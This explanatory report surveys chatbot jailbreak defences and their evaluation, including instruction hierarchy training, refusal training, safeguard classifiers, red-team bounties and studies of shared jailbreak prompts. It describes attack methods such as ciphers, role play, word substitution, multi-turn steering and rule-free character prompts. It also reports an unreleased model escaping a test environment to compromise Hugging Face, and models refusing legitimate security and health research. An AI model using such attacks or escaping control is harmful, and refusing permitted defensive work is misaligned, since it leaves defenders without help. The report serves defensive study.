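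Suppose the kitchenware shop blocks every message that mentions Python. Tested on a collection of old messages that all name the language, the block catches every one. The next visitor is blocked once, then asks for "a small program" instead and gets past the block.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) reports that adaptive attackers got past 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive tests have limits too, because their results depend on the attackers' skill, time, pay and feedback.

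### Ranking the system prompt above the user

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the system prompt priority over the user's message. The paper divides users' instructions into those that fit the system prompt and those that conflict with it. For example, if the system prompt tells the chatbot to act as a car salesman, a customer may ask it to speak Spanish but may not order it to sell a car for a dollar.

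To produce compatible examples, the researchers had a model write requests with several parts, such as one for a poem of a certain length in a certain language. They split the parts between the system prompt and the user's message, and trained the model to answer as if it had received them together. For conflicting examples, they trained it to answer as if the user's instruction were absent, or to refuse if it could not do so. Training on conflicts alone could have taught the model to ignore its users.

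The model's resistance to attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63 percent, and its resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30 percent, although its training included no jailbreaks. It also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, made the attacks adapt during training. Each exercise sets a simple rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and includes a short program that checks whether a reply obeys it. An attacking model with no safety training writes a user message, tests it on the current version of the model being trained, and revises it within a fixed number of tries. The model being trained then answers the final message several times, and the training rewards the answers that obey the rule. As the model improves, the attacker has to find better messages.

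The researchers trained GPT-5 Mini this way and paid 127 people to attack it. The attackers could keep revising their messages, and those who succeeded at a task split a bounty, usually $510.

| System | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After the training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After the training, with an output monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

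The output monitor is a second copy of the model that checks the conversation and the reply for broken rules. When the researchers trained an attacking model specifically to beat the defended one, the attacker's success rate rose steadily, but the monitor slowed the increase. A test using only fixed attacks would not have shown this benefit. On those attacks, add-ons of this kind gave the trained model little extra protection, and some made it worse.

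Tests with fixed attacks also made the original GPT-5 Mini look safer than it was. It resisted 98 to 99 percent of the fixed attempts in a password-guarding test, but people who could adapt their attacks beat it on more than a third of their tasks. The tasks differed, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap.

The evidence for a wider range of current models comes from static tests. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), who all work at the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on single user messages that conflicted with the system prompt. On average, the models obeyed the system prompt 84.6 percent of the time. They obeyed limits on topic and stance 93.8 percent of the time, but bans on all tool use only 53.2 percent of the time. GPT 5.4 averaged 98.3 percent and an open Qwen model 60.4 percent.

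The wording of the system prompt also mattered. On a shared set of direct requests, compliance rose from 78.3 to 93.2 percent when the researchers strengthened the rule, for example by telling the model to ignore attempts to override it. These figures are a fair guide to a visitor's first attempt at changing the subject, but they offer little evidence about repeated attempts.

A model may also detect that a user's instruction conflicts with the system prompt and still follow the user. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models and found that some tended to follow the system prompt, some followed the user, and for others it made no difference where the instruction appeared. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user, but its internal activity indicated which instruction it would follow. Altering that activity raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13 to 53 percent.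 This part of the study covered one model and four conflicts, all about matters such as format and style.

### Reasoning about written rules

A model that reasons before it answers can consider the vendor's rules in its reasoning. OpenAI trained its o1 and o3 models to do this with a method it calls deliberative alignment. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) summarises the method.

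OpenAI takes a request that raises a safety question and adds the written policy on that subject, with an instruction to consult it. A reasoning model then writes out its reasoning and an answer. Another model, which also has the policy, discards the unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the policy from the request and trains the model on the original request, the reasoning that refers to the policy, and the answer. This teaches the model to recall the relevant rule when the request doesn't include it. A further stage of training rewards answers that comply with the policy.

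This should help with the weakness Qi and colleagues found, that refusal training mostly changed the first few words of an answer, because the model can now weigh the request before it writes any of them. But it can still reach the wrong conclusion. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two versions of a technical question about pyrotechnics that sought exactly the same information. It answered the neutral version in full but refused the slightly more suspicious one, after reasoning that the policy forbade an answer. Its decision depended on the user's apparent intent, which a user can change by reframing the request.

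### Giving the safe part of an answer

In August 2025 OpenAI described a different approach, called safe-completion training, which it had used in GPT-5. The company trains the model to judge what its answer would contain, rather than whether the request deserves an answer. The model can answer in full, give general information without usable detail, or decline and suggest something else.

During training, one model scores each answer's safety, s, and another scores its helpfulness, h. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

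r = h × s

Suppose a user asks how thieves steal cars. Step-by-step instructions might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0.1 for safety, for a reward of 0.09. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A broad overview of common methods, with advice on protecting a car, might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give the overview. Useful alternatives count as helpful even when the model declines the request.

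OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity. The test is now whether the answer would make wrongdoing materially easier, rather than whether the user is seeking advice on wrongdoing. A user who states a clear intention to do harm still gets a refusal.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and collected four answers to each. The new training made answers safer when a request could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and safety stayed about the same when the request was openly malicious. It also made the remaining mistakes less severe and the safe answers more helpful.

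This is good evidence about the requests people actually send to ChatGPT, but nobody was revising those prompts to get round the new training. The approach should make lying about the reason for a request less useful, since dangerous details can do harm whoever asks for them. It offers less protection when a user combines answers that are each harmless on their own.

Other researchers try to improve a model's refusals without changing which requests it refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, adjusts a model's internal activity so that the model explains its refusals and offers alternatives.

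### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

A safeguard classifier can stop a harmful answer that the model's own training failed to prevent. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's method for training classifiers starts with a written list of permitted and restricted content, which the company calls a constitution. The list permits explanations of school chemistry, for instance, and restricts advice on acquiring controlled chemicals. A model without refusal training writes requests and answers of both kinds. Software then translates and rephrases them and applies known jailbreaks, and another model invents new attacks. Anthropic trains the classifiers on this text, along with ordinary harmless material. To cover a new danger, it can change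 the list and generate more examples.

One classifier checks the user's input. Another checks the reply as the model writes it, and estimates after each token how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the reply. This lets users see an answer as it appears, though they may also see the harmless beginning of a blocked one.

The evidence comes from two contests with people and one synthetic test.

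| Test | What attacked the system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Private bounty, on a prototype | 183 active participants, about 4,700 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Synthetic test, on an improved version | 10,000 computer-generated prompts | Success fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak |

In the bounty, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one method that would extract answers to ten forbidden questions. It told participants how the system worked and usually let them try again after learning which answers had counted. They submitted 113 reports, and none contained all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. The best participant got six answers that matched an unguarded model's detail, counted across all their reports.

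But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it impractical to release. Many of the more successful participants also exploited weaknesses in the grader rather than getting past the classifiers. They reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or obtained very long answers that happened to mention many of the points on the grader's list. One report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak relied on a software error that released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a reply.

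The fall from 86 to 4.4 percent was measured only in the synthetic test, which used a later version that covered chemical weapons. The prompts combined published jailbreaks, ciphers, translations and attacks designed to evade classifiers. The researchers had removed prompts that failed even on a model without refusal training, so 86 percent is not the success rate of a typical jailbreak. Some of the attacks were new to the classifiers, but the researchers did not change any prompt in response to a refusal.

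This version was much more practical. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was not statistically significant, though it was more noticeable on chemistry questions. Running the classifiers added 23.7 percent to computing costs.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the project, describes a test open to anyone from 3 to 10 February 2025, in which participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline universal, and paid the four a total of $55,000. The most successful strategies included using ciphers, role play and replacing suspicious words with harmless ones.

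The participants had two advantages over a real attacker. They could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, which someone without expertise would struggle to judge. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, whereas it could update them in a deployed product. Even so, the demonstration is the best evidence on the 2025 system, and it shows that when several hundred people try to get past the classifiers, a few can succeed within a week.

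Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated version of its safety defenses on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*).

### The January 2026 successor

Further attacks revealed a weakness in checking inputs and replies separately. A user could scatter a forbidden question through harmless text, or have the model replace chemical names with food names so that the reply looked innocent by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's response.

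The company first replaced the input classifier with one that reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. This worked well enough that the separate output check was no longer needed. Attackers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. A weakness counted as serious if one method extracted answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. But the new design cost 50% more to run.

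Anthropic then added a smaller classifier, which needed less compute, in front of the larger one. It checked all traffic and passed about a tenth to the larger classifier. Many false alarms were acceptable because the small classifier only referred suspicious exchanges and did not block them. Participants in the bounty found no universal jailbreak of this version, but experts outside the bounty found one, with substantial effort and automated tools.

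The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe that reads the chatbot model's own internal activity. The model has already done that computing to write its reply, so the probe costs almost nothing. The probe refers about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the whole system adds about 1 percent to computing costs.

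People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and sent it about 198,000 queries. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest result of all the systems they tested, but one weakness is very little to base a comparison on. If the final system were as easy to break as the previous generation, and weaknesses turned up at random, there would be about a 12 percent chance of finding no more than one in that many queries. If it were as easy to break as the version that outside experts broke, the chance would be about 48 percent. The test is consistent with a real improvement in security, but the fall in cost is much better established.

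The size of the reported fall in refusals depends on the baseline. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new system flagged 0.05 percent of queries. Anthropic calls this an 87 percent drop from the 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper. However, in their own comparison, Cunningham and colleagues give the previous generation a rate of 0.073 percent, which would make the drop about a third. The two intermediate versions had lower rates than the final one, at 0.038 and 0.036 percent.

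These classifiers cover only a few subjects in which a single successful attack could do great harm. The proofs about filters suggest that even on these subjects, a good record against today's attackers cannot guarantee that the classifiers will catch every disguise.

### Watching conversations and accounts

Checking the whole exchange also helps against gradual escalation, but it covers only one conversation. To look across conversations, a vendor can record how often each account triggers a classifier.

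In its account of the 2025 demonstration, Anthropic suggests that a company could watch for and investigate users who repeatedly set off its classifiers, and update the classifiers if it discovers a new weakness. Participants in the demonstration sent nearly 900 messages each on average, and in a real product many of their failed attempts would have left a record.

A low rate of false alarms makes such records informative. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05 percent of harmless messages at random. Someone who sends 1,000 harmless messages then has about a one-in-6,000 chance of five or more flags, so five flags would be a good reason to look at the account. But false alarms are not random in practice. A toxicology student might trigger five in an afternoon, so a person should review the conversations before the vendor suspends anyone.

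Account monitoring looks for attackers by their failed attempts, which a test of single prompts ignores. Attackers still get round it by opening new accounts or copying other people's methods, and it doesn't work on models that people run on their own computers.

### Two proposals from 2026

Researchers have also proposed defences that work inside the model. Zhang and colleagues sorted jailbreaks by competing objectives and mismatched generalisation to test a detector they had built. The detector keeps a set of ordinary harmless prompts and records which of them a new prompt most resembles at each stage of the model's processing. A jailbreak tends to start out close to harmful requests and drift towards harmless ones. The detector learns how these resemblances normally change from stage to stage and flags unusual patterns, so it needs no examples of jailbreaks.

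The detector that Zhang and colleagues tested caught 95 percent of jailbreaks on Llama 2 7B, while wrongly flagging 5 percent of ordinary prompts and 2 percent of harmless prompts with alarming words in them. It still caught 85 percent on Vicuna 7B when the attackers knew how it worked. Earlier detectors did far worse against such attackers. An adaptive attack with full access to the model and one of these earlier detectors jailbroke the model and escaped detection 78 percent of the time on Llama and 90 percent on Vicuna.

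Those attackers could inspect the model's parameters, which a chatbot's users cannot. But the detector's developers designed the test, and both models are small and date from 2023. The false alarms would also be a serious problem in a product. If one prompt in a thousand is a jailbreak, a detector with these error rates will flag about 95 jailbreaks and 5,000 harmless prompts in every 100,000. The detector could still refer prompts to a better classifier, as Anthropic's probe does.

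In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) try to make refusal training less fragile. In many models, refusals depend heavily on a few thousand neurons (the network's small computing units), which someone who can edit the model can switch off. The researchers find these neurons by comparing the model's activity on closely matched harmful and harmless prompts, then disable them gradually, strongest first, while training the model to keep refusing. By the end, all of these neurons are disabled, and the model has to rely on other parts of the network to refuse.

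In four open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, this defence reduced the success rate of some attacks by up to 90 percent. It also helped against jailbreaks that only change the prompt, although the training included no examples of them. As a partial test of adaptation, the researchers let an attacker disable three times as many neurons as before, and the attacker had minimal success. They did not consider attackers who retrain the model. The result with more disabled neurons matters most for open models, and is weak evidence about a chatbot user who keeps inventing new wordings.

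### The cost of refusing too much

A vendor can make almost any defence look stronger by making the model refuse more requests. When Guo and colleagues trained a model without the exercises that penalise needless refusals, it obeyed the higher-ranking instruction slightly more often, 95.7 percent of the time instead of 94.1. But its score on harmless requests that resembled forbidden ones fell from 95.0 to 83.1 percent, and its helpfulness score in safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77.3 to 61.3 percent.

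Average block rates also hide differences between users. Most people barely notice a classifier that blocks one query in 2,000, but the blocked queries come disproportionately from people whose work resembles an attack. Sharma and colleagues saw this with chemistry, and security analysts have the same problem because they need to examine malicious software and explain how break-ins work.

Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, calls this friction a penalty on defenders that attackers avoid. Bianco works at Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco. The main example is a breach in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. OpenAI had removed the model's safeguards for the test. Hugging Face's usual commercial model refused to help analyse the breach, so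 the company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open model.

Hugging Face had the expertise to switch models at short notice, but Bianco points out that most organisations do not. Attackers can choose an open model with fewer restrictions or remove a model's safety training themselves. Bianco advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to keep an alternative ready. In *Sorry, I can't help with that* (Bianco, 2026), published two days later, Bianco accepts the need for limits but wants each organisation to set its own and to lift particular ones when someone with authority approves.

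Looser rules also help attackers. A model that explains a working exploit to an analyst will explain it to an attacker who claims to be one, and the text of the two requests may be identical. Bianco's argument is strongest if open models are nearly as good as the restricted ones, because a refusal then barely hinders an attacker. Bianco thinks open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. But defenders can then use open models too, and their main difficulty is the trouble of setting one up in advance. If the restricted models are still clearly better, refusals deny attackers something valuable but also hinder defenders more.

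Verified access is a compromise between these positions. The vendor keeps strict rules for the public and relaxes some of them for people whose identity and work it has checked. The decision then depends on a credential, which users can't get by rewording a prompt, rather than on a claim to be a security researcher, which anyone can make in a conversation. The vendor can also limit the exception to certain subjects and record how the customer uses it.

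The vendor still has to decide who qualifies, and a stolen account would give a criminal the same access. Small firms and independent researchers may find it harder than large companies to prove what they do. Verification also takes time, so a company in Hugging Face's position would need approval before the breach.

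## Tests of released products by outside attackers

Someone who attacks a released chatbot faces all its defences at once, including refusal training, classifiers and account suspension. Laboratory benchmarks usually test the model alone and report a success rate. Tests of finished products more often measure the effort needed to succeed, in hours of an expert's time or in dollars.

These testers usually tell the vendor what they found so that the vendor can fix the weakness. An attack may therefore no longer work by the time the public reads about it, though a similar attack may.

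### Hours to a universal jailbreak

The fullest record comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body founded in 2023. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it has about 100 staff and £360 million of public money but no regulatory power, and vendors do not tell it how they train their leading models. It works with their cooperation and keeps much of its research private.

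Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which work on most requests in a forbidden category. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the testing team, contrasts these with getting a model to make one toxic remark. A harmful project takes many questions, so an attacker needs a method that keeps working.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of work on more than 30 leading systems. The testers found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they attacked. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

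However, the effort this took had increased. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological weapons. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours because the expert had to invent a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

Part of that gap exists because someone had already published the first weakness, so the tester did not have to find it. If someone posted the second jailbreak online, the next attacker might also need only minutes, until the vendor blocked it. The comparison also rests on one test of each system, and the institute did not name the systems. It is good evidence that a specialist now needs most of a working day to break a well-defended product, but weaker evidence of how fast safeguards in general are improving.

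### Differences between subjects and vendors

The seven-hour figure comes from one of the most heavily defended subjects. Davies gave the times as five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Some safeguards, such as Anthropic's classifiers, cover only a few subjects. A subject with few legitimate uses is also easier to block, because the vendor annoys fewer honest customers. The institute found that even within a well-defended subject, some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

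Resistance to jailbreaks varies as much by vendor as by the subject of the request. Some recent systems failed against basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others withstood attacks by specialists for many hours. The AI Security Institute attributes the difference mainly to how much each company spends on defences and which products it chooses to protect with its best ones.

More capable models were not generally harder to break. The institute used data from a public contest it ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked many models. It compared each model's resistance with its score on a standard test of scientific knowledge and found an R² of 0.097, so differences in score accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance.

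Open-weight models are the hardest to protect, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards and the vendor cannot fix copies already downloaded. Davies estimated that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems.

### Hacking safeguards in 2026

In May 2026 The New York Times reported that Davies's team had recently obtained hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. That is far longer than the 10 minutes Davies had given for subjects other than biology. The two figures come from different models and requests, but they suggest that OpenAI had extended its stronger safeguards to hacking.

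OpenAI describes its next major test in the system card for GPT-5.6. Vendors publish a system card with a new model to set out its abilities and the results of safety tests. According to the card, this was OpenAI's most intensive safeguard testing up to then. It involved human experts, outside testers and an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of processor time, or about 80 years on a single processor.

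The AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of the card. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model acted as an agent, finding weaknesses in software and developing ways to exploit them. They also appeared not to lower the model's scores on public hacking tests, so they caused little of the jailbreak tax, the loss of ability that Nikolić and colleagues had measured in older models.

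OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and blocked them before release, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The automated search may well have already removed many other weaknesses. Even so, a few outside experts quickly found attacks that 80 processor-years of automated search had missed, which is a strong argument for having such experts test a product before launch.

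In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools spread, the hours an expert needs to break a system will become a poorer measure of its security, because attacks will depend mainly on computing power and the number of queries.

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. It bases this on its own tests and on attacks by outsiders. According to the system card, OpenAI retried jailbreaks from earlier rounds to make sure they no longer worked, and ran new automated attacks. It also trained the model to refuse more when the user's account is flagged as high-risk.

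### The price of a jailbreak

Comparing a model with its predecessor can show improvement, but it doesn't let customers compare vendors. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in California, makes this criticism in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and offers a common measure, the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

Researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic components and wrote software to recombine them. In July 2026 they reported the results of sending four models several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and hacking threats. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one of these areas.

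| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all areas, $24 for hacking alone |

Some components that worked on the weaker models came from public forums, and FAR.AI estimates that a person could find them there in about 15 minutes. The estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so someone starting from nothing would have to spend more. But they also assume that the attacker has little skill. For some models, an expert who learned from each result could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

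The result for GPT-5.6 Sol seems to conflict with the AI Security Institute's findings. OpenAI had blocked the institute's attacks by the time it released the model, which may explain some of the difference. The method probably explains more, because FAR.AI's software recombined known techniques, while the institute's experts could invent new ones. The experts' time is also cheap by comparison, since the institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to about $195,000 a year, or roughly $600 for six hours. However, few people have the skill, and that may protect these models more than the price of computing does.

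Anthropic told WIRED that the findings reflected "sustained investment" in its safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, did not respond to the magazine.

FAR.AI argues that attackers will move to the least protected model they can reach. The AI Security Institute accepts that protecting every model of a given ability is very difficult, but argues that strong safeguards on the most capable ones still delay misuse and give others time to prepare. As with Bianco's argument about open models, much depends on how capable the less protected models are.

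### Cisco's tests and the figure of 88 percent

In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The researchers gradually steered each conversation around the model's restrictions. Constantin (2026) summarised the report for The Next Web in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, and the headline also gave attack success rates of up to 88 percent.

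Cisco's figure of five turns and the AI Security Institute's figure of seven hours can both be right, because Cisco's testers needed only one conversation to produce a disallowed answer, while the Institute was looking for a method that would work on request after request. "Information about biological weapons" can also mean anything from a textbook fact to usable instructions.

The 88 percent figure almost certainly comes from a different Cisco study, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which was published in May and did not specifically test biology. Conley and Chang tested 15 commercial models with 2,006 single-message attacks each and a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt during the conversation. The highest success rate was 88.3 percent, for Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning switched off.

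| Model | Single messages | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.1% | 7.9% |

These rates cover many kinds of harm, including hate speech and profanity. In most categories, Cisco ran only about five conversational attacks on each model, too few to give a meaningful rate for any one subject. It also picked many of the prompts because they tended to succeed, and it tested the models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product. The study therefore does not support a claim that attackers can get answers to biological-weapon questions from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini 88 percent of the time.

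The study is more useful to a company choosing a model. Switching on reasoning halved the success rate of conversational attacks on Grok, so a deployer who turns it off to save time or money may unknowingly make the chatbot easier to attack. A model's resistance to single-message attacks was also a poor guide to its resistance in conversation. GPT-5.4 did much worse in conversations and Nova 2 Lite did much better. The two sets of attacks were different, however, so the number of turns may not fully explain these changes.

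Cisco sells security products for AI systems, and alarming results help to sell them. This is a reason to check which models and questions a headline is based on, though not to dismiss Cisco's measurements.

Stricter safeguards can also block legitimate researchers. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. According to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's findings, OpenAI executives told staff that models should not refuse too often, for fear of blocking health researchers.

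### A patch and a slight change

Mindgard, a British start-up that sells security testing for AI systems, reported a way to make ChatGPT's image generator create sexualised images of real and fictitious people. Its *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) dates the discovery to 1 January 2026, the report to OpenAI to 28 January and publication to 19 February.

That spring its researchers also got ChatGPT to produce graphic violence and sexual images by slightly altering a popular prompt that people had been using to make funny pictures. They told OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply, according to the BBC's report, which the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline republished. The researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got round the block.

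After the BBC contacted OpenAI in June, the company took further action, saying it had investigated the trend and added safeguards against this type of prompt. Mindgard then changed the wording slightly and got disturbing images again, as TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) also reports. Graphic Online, which also carried the BBC's report, published a redacted image that Mindgard had made after OpenAI said it had dealt with the prompt.

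The prompt was hard to block because it did not describe anything forbidden. According to InternetUA's *Достатньо одного промпту* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the researchers did not specify a violent scene, and ChatGPT supplied the content. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder and a computer scientist at Lancaster University, said the instruction looked entirely safe to an AI system. Like the kitchenware shop's block on the word "Python", a request filter that recognises one such wording can still miss another.

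A filter that examines the finished picture should not depend on the prompt's wording. OpenAI says it has several layers of protection to stop images that break its policies from reaching users, so in these cases the later layers also failed. Mindgard's evidence does not show how often they fail, because the researchers needed only one altered prompt that worked, and the new safeguards may have stopped many others.

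Publicity seems to have got a faster response than the private report. Publicity also benefits Mindgard, which pays for its own research and gains customers by being known for it. A government institute needs publicity less, but outsiders can check less of its work.

### What counts as breaking a safeguard

A claimed bypass is harder to confirm for text than for violent images, where anyone can see that the filter has failed. In June 2026, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny posted an alleged bypass of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic disputed it, saying it had found no evidence that anyone had got past its strongest safeguards to produce truly dangerous content, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. A prompt can get past the model's refusal training without getting past the classifiers.

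The US government soon ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, and the company complied by withdrawing both models from everyone. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. When it made Fable 5 available again, Anthropic published a list of the hacking-related harms that its classifiers are and are not meant to stop, and a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

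A shared scale would make it easier to compare such incidents, but the vendor has an obvious interest in how failures are defined. If its list omits a subject, a jailbreak on that subject does not count as a failure of the classifiers, even if the answer would appall a customer.

### Whether defenders are gaining

The companies that spend most on safeguards have made it harder to get disallowed answers about biological weapons and, more recently, hacking. An attack that once took minutes now takes a specialist hours, and cheap combinations of old tricks no longer work on the best-protected models. But specialists can still succeed, as a few did in Anthropic's public test of its Constitutional Classifiers. In July 2026, an attacker with $58 and the right software could still succeed against other companies' models.

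On subjects that vendors consider less dangerous, attackers have kept up with defences or moved ahead of them. OpenAI's image safeguards failed against one method in January and another in May, and the second still worked after two apparent fixes. The company was blocking prompts as people reported them, which lets attackers respond with new ones.

Money helps explain the pattern. Governments pay for tests of whether chatbots will help with weapons or hacking because these could threaten the public, and vendors pay bounties for the same subjects. Security companies choose findings that will attract attention. None has much reason to spend seven hours finding out whether a kitchenware shop's chatbot will promise a customer a refund, so the shop will usually have to pay for that test itself.

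## Records of what users and criminals do

Most people who persuade a chatbot to give disallowed answers leave no public record. Researchers learn about them mainly from prompts that users post online, logs that attackers expose by accident, and user accounts that vendors catch.

### Prompts shared online in 2023

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the main early collection, gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, the messaging service Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. People had posted them between December 2022 and December 2023, ChatGPT's first year. The paper classed 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' own labels.

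Of the 803 accounts that shared the jailbreaks, 632 shared only one, so Shen and colleagues infer that most contributors were amateurs. But 28 accounts kept working on their prompts for more than 100 days, and the busiest, a Discord account, refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days.

Many prompts were edited copies of others, so the researchers grouped them by similar wording into 131 families. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts, and on average two accounts shared prompts from each of these small families over 42 days. The 11 larger families lasted 208 days on average, probably because users passed on prompts that worked. In the oldest and most widespread family, users asked ChatGPT to play a character free of OpenAI's rules. This family first appeared in January 2023 and stopped spreading that October.

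To find out how long the prompts kept working, the researchers combined five from each of the 11 large families with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's policy restricted, and tested them on three versions of GPT-3.5.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Plain question answered | With a jailbreak, on average | With the best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
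| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The model answered many of the plain questions because some concerned subjects such as political campaigning, which it nearly always discussed even without a jailbreak. On fraud, the March version answered under 1 percent of plain questions and 63 percent of those with a jailbreak.

By November, the model was much less likely to answer a question with a popular jailbreak added than the same question asked plainly. The new version refused to add one and one when the sum came with an old jailbreak, so it was probably reacting to the jailbreak text rather than the question. Such a patch is fragile, since random typing errors in a tenth of the words raised the best prompt's success rate to 86 percent. The average prompt gained less, reaching 39 percent at best, which was still slightly below the rate for a plain question.

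Users adapted too, and jailbreaks were longest in the months when OpenAI released updates. Some Discord users asked others not to post their prompts publicly, in case OpenAI noticed. One family of jailbreaks took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. A collection of public prompts therefore tends to miss the ones their writers most wanted to protect.

Prompts from 2023 still circulate. According to Stevens in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, the security company Bitsight searched forums, code repositories and private channels between July 2025 and July 2026 and found several old prompts, including one that a criminal forum had advertised free of charge since 2023. Stevens adds that many early jailbreaks never worked reliably. People may keep sharing a prompt long after it stops working, since copying it takes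 almost no effort.

### Curiosity, pranks and refusals that annoy people

Most of the people who posted these prompts may not have been criminals. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed dozens of people who try to make language models misbehave. They found that the main motives were curiosity and fun, with some concern about the harm the models might do. The interviewees were enthusiasts willing to discuss their hobby, so the interviews are weak evidence about people with something to hide.

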